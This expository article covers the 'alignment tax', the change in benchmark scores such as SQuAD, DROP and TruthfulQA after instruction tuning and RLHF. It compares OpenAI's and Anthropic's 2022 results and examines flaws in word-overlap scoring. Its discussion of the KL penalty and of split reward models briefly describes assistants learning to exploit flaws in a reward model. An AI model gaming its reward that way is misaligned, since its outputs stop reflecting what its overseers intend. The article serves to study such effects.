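# The Alignment Tax: What RLHF and Instruction Tuning Cost in Factual Accuracy and Reading Comprehension

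## What the alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is the performance that a language model loses, on tasks people care about, because its developers trained it to behave as they intended. A developer starts by training a large network on web pages and other text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests, so the developer trains it again to make an assistant, first on examples of good answers and then on human judgements about which answers are better. This further training makes the model much more useful, but it can also lower the model's scores on some tests, including reading comprehension, and change how often the model makes false statements. If a score rises instead, the gain is called an alignment bonus.

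### The term and its history

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "alignment tax" before anyone had applied it to test scores. In his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he used it to mean what is lost, in money or capability, by insisting on AI systems that try to do what people want, and he discussed ways to reduce it. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, keeps this broad sense and credits Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax: getting developers to bear it, through persuasion or coordination among them, and reducing it with better methods. An Alignment Forum entry by markovial and Dakara describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is total, an aligned system can do nothing, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none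 at all.

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made the alignment tax measurable. They studied simple ways of making a general-purpose assistant helpful, honest and harmless, such as putting a prompt before the conversation, and compared the model's performance with and without that prompt.

At about the same time, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a reward learned from human comparisons of answers. The paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 that follows instructions. During RLHF, scores fell below GPT-3's on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on a test of common-sense sentence completion and on translation from French. The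 paper called this an alignment tax.

"Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and a tax gives customers an incentive to use more capable but unaligned models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), made the same point to a wider public. Losing a few points on a reading test matters little in itself, but it would matter a good deal if it led people not to use the safer model.

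Usage has been loose from the start. In their results, Ouyang and colleagues apply the term to any drop that RLHF causes. In their discussion they reserve it for drops that nobody manages to repair. Later authors have not settled the matter. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) offers a clean formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before alignment training, and θ_safe is the model after it. A positive difference is a tax and a negative one is a bonus, so the formula does not assume that a tax exists in a given case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". That definition assumes the tax always occurs,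 which is a question for experiments.

The list of costs has also grown to include a narrower range of outputs and worse calibration, both of which are counted in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026). A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model can keep its test scores and still lose calibration, and its users then can't rely on its confidence to tell good answers from guesses.

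### From base model to assistant

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 in three sizes, of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and trained each in three steps.

The first step is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured in the usual way by how well they predicted answers they had not seen. The researchers still trained for 16 passes because longer training improved people's ratings of the models' answers. They were therefore already using human preferences to choose the model before reinforcement learning began.

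The second step produces a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people will prefer. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the reward, a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is 50%. If the first reward is higher by one, the chance is about 73%. The contractors' instructions matter here. While labelling the training data they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, and only in the final evaluations did the order change. An invented fact lowers the reward only to the extent that contractors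 spotted it and marked the answer down.

The third step is reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers from the model, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the better-scoring ones in limited steps. It maximises

$$E_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, E_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

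The first term is the expected reward. D is the set of prompts, x is a prompt from D, π is the model being trained, and y is an answer that π generates. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model from which training began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π generates. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, so an answer that is twice as probable under π as under π_ref has 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014, subtracted from its reward. The penalty is meant to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

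The objective has no term for reading comprehension or truth. The KL penalty protects older skills indirectly, by discouraging change on the prompts in D, few of which resemble a reading test. When contractors sorted a sample of the customer prompts by type, 2.6% were questions about a supplied text and 45.6% were open-ended generation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also trained a variant, PPO-ptx, with a pretraining mix, in which the model keeps learning to predict ordinary text like that used to train GPT-3 alongside the reinforcement learning.

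Many later models replace the third step with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution linking the reward to the best possible model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, though it still uses the reference model and β.

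### Reading tests and memory tests

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs paragraphs with questions whose answers are phrases in the paragraph. In its first version every question had an answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most closely related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions so that each paragraph still contains a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on the hunting of whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act is the plausible wrong answer.

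The correct response to an unanswerable question is to decline to answer, which scores 1. Any other response scores 0. About half the questions are unanswerable, so a program that always declines gets 48.9 out of 100 on the test set, and would get about 50 on the 11,873 development questions that Ouyang and colleagues used. Humans get 89.5. A score in the forties or fifties is therefore hard to interpret, because a program could get it without reading anything. The data are also a little noisy. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable by hand and found that 93 were unanswerable.

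*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage. A typical passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. The answer, 4,300,000, is not in the text. About two thirds of the answers are numbers. Crowdworkers could submit only questions that an existing reading system had failed to answer. When the dataset appeared, expert humans scored 96.4 and the best existing system scored 32.7.

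Both tests supply the text that the answer depends on, whereas a closed-book test gives only the question, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. TruthfulQA, which Ouyang and colleagues also ran, is a closed-book test of 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It also treats abstention differently, counting "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, which is why Ouyang and colleagues reported both the share of true answers and the share that were true and informative.

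A drop in reading comprehension scores doesn't reliably predict a drop in factual accuracy, or the reverse. The training that lowered InstructGPT's reading scores mostly raised its results on TruthfulQA.

The same distinction applies to invented content, usually called "hallucination". A closed-domain hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not contain, such as a detail in a summary that is missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world, made from memory. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers list both as failures of truthfulness, but the hallucination rates in their paper cover only the closed-domain kind. A closed-domain hallucination can still be true, as when a model adds a correct date to a summary. Answering "Bald Eagle Protection Act" to the treaty question is also a closed-domain hallucination,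 and half of SQuAD 2.0 in effect tests for that fault.

### Scoring by word overlap

SQuAD and DROP both use a score from 0 to 100 known as F1. As *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind the first version of the dataset, defines it, the scorer strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", treats the model's answer and the reference answer as unordered bags of words, and measures their overlap. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. *BOS Summary* (2026), which applies the same scoring to another passage-based test, writes out the formulas:

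$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is precision and R is recall. An answer with no shared words scores zero.

A DROP item that Ouyang and colleagues print as an example shows what this does. The passage gives the age distribution of a city: 55.2% are from 18 to 24, 15.3% are from 25 to 44, and the other groups are smaller. The question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44". Without its two articles, this sentence has ten words, three of which match the reference. Precision is 3/10 and recall is 3/3, so F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3, or about 46%.

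| Answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 44 | yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 100 |
| The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44 | yes | 3/10 | 3/3 | 46 |
| 18 to 24 | no | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33 |

The full-sentence answer is correct but loses more than half the marks, while the wrong answer in the last row gets 33 points for the word "to". Dua and colleagues anticipated the second problem and set F1 to zero whenever the numbers in the answer do not match those in the reference, but this rule does not raise the score of the correct but wordy answer.

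People also lose points this way. On the first version of SQuAD, human answers reached an F1 of only 86.8, and most mismatches came from phrases one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Assistants are more likely to lose points this way, because contractors who reward helpfulness may well reward complete sentences. Some of a measured tax could therefore reflect a change of style, and researchers have since audited the scoring to find out how much.

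The prompt can reduce the problem. A few-shot prompt includes several worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt has none. For SQuAD and DROP, Ouyang and colleagues added four other passages with questions and answers, which show the model how short a reply should be. A model that declines to answer may also lose credit for its wording, because their SQuAD prompt asks for the exact phrase "Not in background".

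### The choice of baseline

A tax is a difference between two scores, so its size depends on which earlier model supplies the first one. For a model that has gone through both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the total splits into two parts:

$$\Phi_{\text{base}} - \Phi_{\text{RL}} = (\Phi_{\text{base}} - \Phi_{\text{SFT}}) + (\Phi_{\text{SFT}} - \Phi_{\text{RL}})$$

Comparing the final model with the base model measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, while comparing it with the instruction-tuned model measures only the effect of reinforcement learning. The two effects can differ greatly in size or go in opposite directions, in which case a gain at one stage hides a loss at the other. On zero-shot DROP, for example, the largest PPO model of Ouyang and colleagues scored 14.5 points below GPT-3 but only 2.7 points below the instruction-tuned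 model. Most of the loss therefore occurred during instruction tuning, but a reader who saw only the comparison with GPT-3 could attribute it to reinforcement learning.

Even the second figure, 2.7 points, only approximates the effect of reinforcement learning by itself, because reinforcement learning did not start from the instruction-tuned model in the published results. That model was trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Reinforcement learning started from another version of the same base model, which the researchers had trained for two passes with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in.

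Recent papers use both baselines. The formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the model before any alignment training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their makers had already tuned to follow instructions, and looks for what they lose in a further round of preference training. Anything those models lost in the earlier tuning is not counted as tax. This is the right comparison for an engineer deciding whether to run one more round of training, but it doesn't measure what a base model loses when it is turned into an assistant.

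## Before-and-after scores in the 2022 laboratory papers

In 2022 two laboratories published test scores from before and after RLHF and came to nearly opposite conclusions. OpenAI reported an alignment tax, with its largest model losing the most. Anthropic reported that scores fell for its small models and rose for its large ones.

### InstructGPT's reading scores

Ouyang and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 at each of their three sizes: the base model, the instruction-tuned model (SFT), the model after reinforcement learning (PPO), and the variant with a pretraining mix (PPO-ptx). The name InstructGPT normally means PPO-ptx, and plain PPO served mainly as a comparison. At 175 billion parameters the F1 scores were:

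| Test and prompt | Base (GPT-3) | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

Subtracting one column from another gives an estimate of how much of each loss came from each training stage. It is not exact because the PPO models did not start from the exact model in the SFT column.

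| Test and prompt | Instruction tuning (SFT minus base) | Reinforcement learning (PPO minus SFT) | Both stages (PPO minus base) | With pretraining mix (PPO-ptx minus base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | −3.85 | −13.95 | −17.80 | +0.18 |
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | −6.63 | −13.99 | −20.62 | −4.45 |
| DROP, few-shot | +0.58 | −8.07 | −7.49 | −1.93 |
| DROP, zero-shot | −11.74 | −2.71 | −14.45 | −12.30 |

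On few-shot SQuAD, nearly four fifths of the loss came during reinforcement learning. The PPO model scored 51.95, close to the score of about 50 that a program could get by declining every question, and it scored below that without worked examples. On zero-shot DROP, most of the loss came before reinforcement learning.

On DROP, the SFT model scored 15.79 without worked examples and 35.85 with four of them, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still do the counting and arithmetic once it had seen what an answer should look like, so much of its zero-shot loss probably came from the form of its answers. The loss from reinforcement learning is harder to explain this way, because it remains on both tests even with four worked examples.

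Mixing in pretraining data removed all of the few-shot loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of the few-shot loss on DROP, but it recovered only 2.15 of the 14.45 points lost on zero-shot DROP. Ouyang and colleagues write that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 in few-shot tests of DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation. At the largest model size, however, their table shows the two models level on few-shot SQuAD, with PPO-ptx behind only in the zero-shot case.

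Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of 14 points, but it could explain the differences of 0.18 and 0.58 points. The SQuAD scores are averages over 11,873 questions, each scored between 0 and 100, so the standard error of an average is at most 50/√11,873, or about 0.46 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is at most about 0.65 points. For DROP, with 9,536 questions, the corresponding limit is about 0.72 points.

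That calculation covers only chance in the choice of questions. Training also involves chance, because the same procedure with a different random seed produces a different model, and the table has only one training run per model. The researchers did run PPO-ptx with three seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, for 512,000 episodes instead of the usual 256,000 (an episode is one prompt and one answer). Scores on SQuAD and DROP were above GPT-3's early in training and fell slightly below them later. Whether a small difference is a gain or a loss can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

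### The loss by model size

The 175B results are the ones people usually quote, but the smaller models behaved differently. These are the changes from SFT to PPO at each size:

| Test and prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | +1.49 | −1.57 | −13.95 |
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | +8.49 | +0.89 | −13.99 |
| DROP, few-shot | −2.23 | −3.88 | −8.07 |
| DROP, zero-shot | +1.41 | −0.89 | −2.71 |

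In every row, the change in score gets worse as the model gets larger. At 1.3B, reinforcement learning raised three of the four scores. On few-shot SQuAD, the 1.3B, 6B and 175B PPO models scored 48.11, 52.34 and 51.95, so the largest model did no better than the 6B model.

Instruction tuning had the opposite pattern on SQuAD. With worked examples, it lowered scores by 12.24 points at 1.3B, 8.42 at 6B and 3.85 at 175B. On zero-shot DROP, however, the loss grew with model size, from 4.39 to 11.74 points. Three sizes with one run each are weak evidence for any trend, but they are enough to rule out a simple rule that larger models lose less.

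The reward model is one possible reason for the large loss at 175B. PPO models of every size were trained with the same 6B reward model, because larger ones were less stable to train and needed much more compute. A 175B model may be better at finding answers that a 6B reward model scores too highly, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this. The reward model's unfamiliarity with reading tests is a less likely reason, since it started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on several public datasets, including DROP.

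### Tests with written answers and tests with options

The researchers also ran several other language tests. QuAC asks a series of connected questions about a paragraph. The Winograd schema test (WSC) asks which noun a pronoun refers to, HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, RTE asks whether a passage supports a conclusion, and SST asks whether a snippet of text is positive or negative. The few-shot scores at 175B were:

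| Test | Form of answer | Base | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (F1) | written | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU, a word-overlap score) | written | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC (% correct) | written | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | chosen | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | chosen | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
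| SST (% correct) | chosen | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

On the first three tests, as on SQuAD and DROP, the model writes its answer. On the other three, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of options. After reinforcement learning, scores on the five written tests fell by between 7 and 18 points. On the tests with options, the largest drop was 3.2 points, and the RTE score rose by almost 10. WSC and RTE have only 104 and 277 questions, so their figures are rough.

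On QuAC, instruction tuning raised GPT-3's score by 3.4 points, and the PPO model then scored 12.8 points lower than the instruction-tuned model. Comparing PPO only with GPT-3 therefore understates how much reinforcement learning lowered the score.

Summarisation also requires written output, but it doesn't fit the pattern. Overlap with the reference summaries rose slightly, from 0.196 for GPT-3 to 0.227 for PPO. These scores may be unreliable, because the table's separate rows for news articles and Reddit posts are identical in all twelve cells. At least one row is presumably a copying error.

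### The gain on TruthfulQA

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, the closed-book test of popular misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts: a question-and-answer prompt with six worked examples, an instruction prompt that tells the model to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and a combination of the two. The table gives the percentage of answers at 175B that were both true and informative, with the percentage that were true, whether or not they were informative, in brackets.

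| Prompt | Base | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 25.1 (28.4) | 27.1 (51.5) | 75.2 (75.5) | 68.9 (71.2) |
| Instruction | 22.6 (57.0) | 25.7 (66.5) | 38.2 (87.9) | 49.4 (81.5) |
| Both | 24.2 (43.8) | 20.6 (85.2) | 58.8 (94.4) | 31.5 (61.0) |

With the question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative tripled. Nearly all of the increase came during reinforcement learning, the stage that lowered the model's SQuAD score by 14 points. Instruction tuning alone raised the share of true answers from 28.4% to 51.5%, but almost half of those gave no information, so the model had mostly learned to avoid the question. After reinforcement learning, it was right much more often and very rarely evasive.

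The size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. For PPO-ptx it is 44 points with the first prompt, 27 with the second and 7 with the third. The paper's introduction describes the overall result as true and informative answers "about twice as often", a fair middle value for ratios from 1.3 to 2.7. Restoring the reading scores also seems to have reduced the gain, since PPO-ptx did worse than plain PPO with two of the three prompts, and much worse with the combined prompt.

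There are some reasons to discount the gain. Some TruthfulQA questions were selected because GPT-3 got them wrong, which disadvantages the baseline, although the improvement is only a couple of points smaller on the remaining questions. It is also unclear who judged the answers. According to the main text, human evaluators did, but the appendix describes specially trained models. A model can also learn to avoid famous myths without knowing any more facts. The labellers also found fewer invented details in answers to customers' closed-domain prompts, but none of the public tests in the paper measures plain recall of facts, whereas one in Anthropic's paper does.

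### Anthropic's alignment bonus

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

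The researchers compared the resulting models with the base models on six benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, while OpenBookQA and ARC contain multiple-choice school science questions. HellaSwag, which OpenAI also used, tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text. Lambada tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, such as which musical featured the song "The Street Where You Live", and accepts several forms of the correct answer.

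Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored lower after alignment training, and Bai and colleagues call their taxes "severe". The 13B and 52B models scored higher than their base models when tested zero-shot and about the same when tested few-shot. When Bai and colleagues consider whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities, they answer with "an almost-categorical no". They also warn that people who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

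Reinforcement learning helped the large models on every test except TriviaQA. The paper plots the scores but doesn't tabulate them or discuss the exception, so it gives no figure for the size of any loss. The headline chart averages TriviaQA with six other tests (counting ARC as two), and gains on those easily outweigh any loss on TriviaQA. But TriviaQA matters more than the other six for factual accuracy, because it is the only one in which the model has to produce a fact without being given options, much as an assistant does when a user asks a factual question.

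The large models improved on TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with size. Anthropic used a version in which the model picks one of several given answers, so evasion could not raise the score. The improvement may be partly due to Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers, which warned that the assistant often made up facts, websites and statistics, and asked them to check its claims and never reward a false one. OpenAI's labellers, by contrast, put helpfulness first when producing the training data. Despite the improvement, Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best route to honesty. Their training closed slightly less than half the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with worked examples.

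The bonus is modest, and much of it seems to come from making existing abilities easier to use. It appears only when the prompt has no worked examples, as one would expect if the training mainly taught the model to recognise what kind of answer is needed. A programming experiment suggests the same. Among models that Anthropic had already trained on Python code, the large ones wrote more correct programs after RLHF and the small ones wrote fewer. But the 52B code model did slightly better without RLHF than with it when researchers gave it a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

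The tax on the small models may also have other explanations. Bai and colleagues caution that almost all the human feedback concerned replies written by 52B models, so the reward model had little training data resembling the small models' replies. They also found the small models harder to train stably. Their multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the prompt, tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores, and they use this to explain why some results improve suddenly with size.

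The RLHF models did do worse than their baseline on one measure, predicting the text of answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, even though they were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. The researchers attributed the worse predictions to training for a different objective.

### Why the two papers disagree

Model size can't explain the disagreement by itself. OpenAI's 175B model had the largest losses of all, which it should not have had if RLHF becomes harmless above 10 billion parameters. Later results from smaller models also weaken the case for that threshold. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training 7B models to rely on the documents supplied to them. Reinforcement learning lowered Vicuna-7b-v1.5's scores by less than 1% on six unrelated tests, and supervised fine-tuning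 lowered them more. Llama-2-7b-chat improved on ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Both models had already been through assistant training, so these figures leave out any earlier loss, and results on a test of mathematical word problems still declined noticeably. Even so, not every round of training causes severe losses in a 7B model.

The choice of tests probably explains much more. Bai and colleagues did not report results for SQuAD, DROP or translation, the tests on which OpenAI's models lost the most. Most of the tests they did report are multiple-choice, and OpenAI's models lost little or gained on tests of that kind. The Anthropic models did not gain on TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. The large models did gain on Lambada, which also requires a written answer, but that answer is a single word that completes a passage, which leaves little room for a change of style.

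HellaSwag is the only test of general ability in both papers, so it allows a fairly direct comparison. Anthropic's large models improved on it, while OpenAI's 175B PPO model lost 3.2 points with worked examples and 3.8 without. So the choice of tests can't be the whole explanation either, although a gap of a few points is much easier to explain than one of 18.

That leaves method, and there are several differences:

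| | OpenAI (Ouyang and colleagues) | Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175B | 52B |
| Training on written demonstrations | yes | no |
| Largest reward model | 6B | 52B |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Pretraining mix | in PPO-ptx only | no |

The HellaSwag result fits well with the fact that Anthropic's models skipped the demonstration stage. OpenAI's few-shot HellaSwag score fell from 79.1 to 74.1 with instruction tuning, and the PPO model scored slightly higher, at 75.9. Anthropic's models started from base models trained to imitate a base model that had been given a helpful-assistant prompt, a much lighter change. But the missing stage can't explain the SQuAD results, because most of OpenAI's loss there at 175B came after instruction tuning.

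The size of the reward model is a better candidate explanation there. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two models' scores were similar at first, then diverged as the assistant learned to produce responses that the first model scored higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust to this. That is consistent with a 6B reward model misdirecting a 175B model's training, but the experiment measured predicted human preference, not reading scores, so the connection is a guess.

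The KL penalty is unlikely to explain why the two labs' results differ. Anthropic's penalty was twenty times weaker than OpenAI's, so weak that its researchers thought it might be unnecessary, yet their large models showed no general tax. OpenAI also found that strengthening its penalty did not fully restore the reading scores.

A direct test would run Anthropic's models on SQuAD and DROP, or OpenAI's on TriviaQA, with the same prompts, but neither paper does this. Each laboratory wrote or chose its own prompts, and the zero-shot and few-shot columns for DROP show how much prompts can matter. Later researchers reused OpenAI's tests. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports F1 on SQuAD and DROP, and accuracy on several multiple-choice tests, for an openly available 3B model that went through instruction tuning and then RLHF. The baseline is the instruction-tuned model, so the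 measured tax covers only reinforcement learning.

None of these scores distinguishes a wrong answer from a correct one in the wrong format. Ouyang and colleagues compared only the text before the first line break with the reference answer, so a model that began with an introductory line could score zero even if its answer was correct. But they released their models' answers on all the tests with written responses, so readers can check whether the PPO model's answers were wrong or just in the wrong format.

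## Whether a lower score means a lost ability

Researchers usually call it forgetting when a model gets a question wrong that it got right before a stage of training. But a drop in score can have three causes, and it doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost an ability.

| Cause of the lower score | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right but worded at length | Have people mark the same answers again | The score rises although the answers have not changed |
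| The ability is there but the prompt no longer elicits it | Change the prompt, or retrain briefly on similar questions that don't give away the test answers | The score returns |
| The ability is gone | Make the same changes to the prompt, or retrain in the same way | The score stays low |

Some of these tests are more conclusive than others. Marking the same answers again settles whether their wording lowered the score, because the model has not changed. If the score recovers under a new prompt or after retraining, the model still had the ability, provided the retraining could not have taught it again. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the ability is lost, because an untried prompt might work better.

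### Correct answers that the scorer rejects

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) provides the most direct evidence on wording. Adlakha and colleagues gave four instruction-following models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and the 7B chat version of Llama-2) factual questions with passages from Wikipedia, but no worked examples. Graduate students marked 1,200 of the answers, all to questions where at least one of the supplied passages contained the answer. Two students marked each answer, and they agreed 92% of the time.

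The students judged 961 answers correct. Of those, 22% were also correct under exact match, which gives credit only when the answer and the reference are the same. F1 did better, but the typical correct answer still scored poorly on it. Recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, matched the students' judgements more closely, and GPT-4's grading matched them most closely.

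| Automatic score (out of 100) | Average for answers people judged correct | Average for answers people judged wrong | Rank correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22 | 0 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 45 | 10 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 85 | 23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as marker | 89 | 13 | 0.67 |

Of the correct answers, 448 had an F1 of 30 or less, and 61% of these were more elaborate than the reference answer. For example, one question was at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference answer was "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca's answer was a full sentence that named the composer, the theatre and the city. The F1 formula gives that sentence a score of about 26.

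Wording can even reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Adlakha and colleagues compared the four models with FiD, a small model trained specifically for that dataset:

| Model | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama-2 is 44 points behind FiD on F1 but almost 5 points ahead on recall. Flan-T5 was also instruction-tuned, yet it kept a high F1, probably because its training data included Natural Questions, which has short reference answers. So the length of a tuned model's answers depends on the answers it learns to imitate, and instruction tuning doesn't have to make them long.

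A model could score 100 on recall by copying out the whole passage. The extra words in an answer can also be unsupported. When the students checked 544 answers against their passages, 85% were fully supported, 9% partly supported and about 6% not supported at all. A low F1 therefore sometimes reflects invented content, but F1 penalises extra words whether or not the passage supports them.

Adlakha and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results how much of an alignment tax is due to wording. The results do show that, without worked examples in the prompt, wording can produce a gap twice as large as any of InstructGPT's losses on SQuAD or DROP.

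### What went wrong with DROP

In 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of openly available models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. Hugging Face investigated with help from a team at the evaluation firm Zeno and found that the software was marking many correct answers wrong.

One fault was in normalisation, the clean-up that the scorer applies before it compares two answers. The scorer converts numbers to a standard form, so a reference answer of "10" becomes "10.0". But it recognised a number only if an ordinary space came after it. If a model correctly answered 10, then started a new line and wrote another passage, the scorer ran the 10 together with the next word and left it as "10", which did not match "10.0".

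The other fault was that the software ended each answer at the first full stop, even when it was a decimal point. It cut 12.25 to 12, and no model received credit for an answer containing a decimal. The same rule let other answers run too long. DROP's prompts contained worked examples, and good models imitated the format so closely that, after answering, they began to make up the next passage and question. This text counted as part of the answer until the first full stop, and the extra words lowered the F1 score.

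This fault affected base models too, because they continued the pattern of the prompt, as a base model should. An assistant that gives its answer and stops would have avoided the problem. A faulty scorer can therefore hide an alignment tax as well as create a false one, depending on which model's output it wrongly marks down.

Hugging Face cut the stored answers at the first line break and rescored them, and the new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other tests. But this could not restore the missing decimals in about 10% of cases, where the reference was a decimal and the software had cut off the model's answer after it got the first part right. Hugging Face estimated that proper results would require rerunning more than half of the examples, at great expense. The evaluation software also closely followed DROP's official scoring code, so that code needed replacing. The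 company removed DROP from the leaderboard until somebody wrote a better version.

These faults can't account for InstructGPT's losses on DROP, because Ouyang and colleagues had cut their models' answers at the first line break from the start. The wider lesson about automatic scoring still applies, to other tests as well as DROP. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard because it had been marking their mathematics unreliably. DROP stayed in use elsewhere. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists it among the reasoning tests for Tülu 3, an assistant trained in the summer of 2024.

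### Declining in the wrong words

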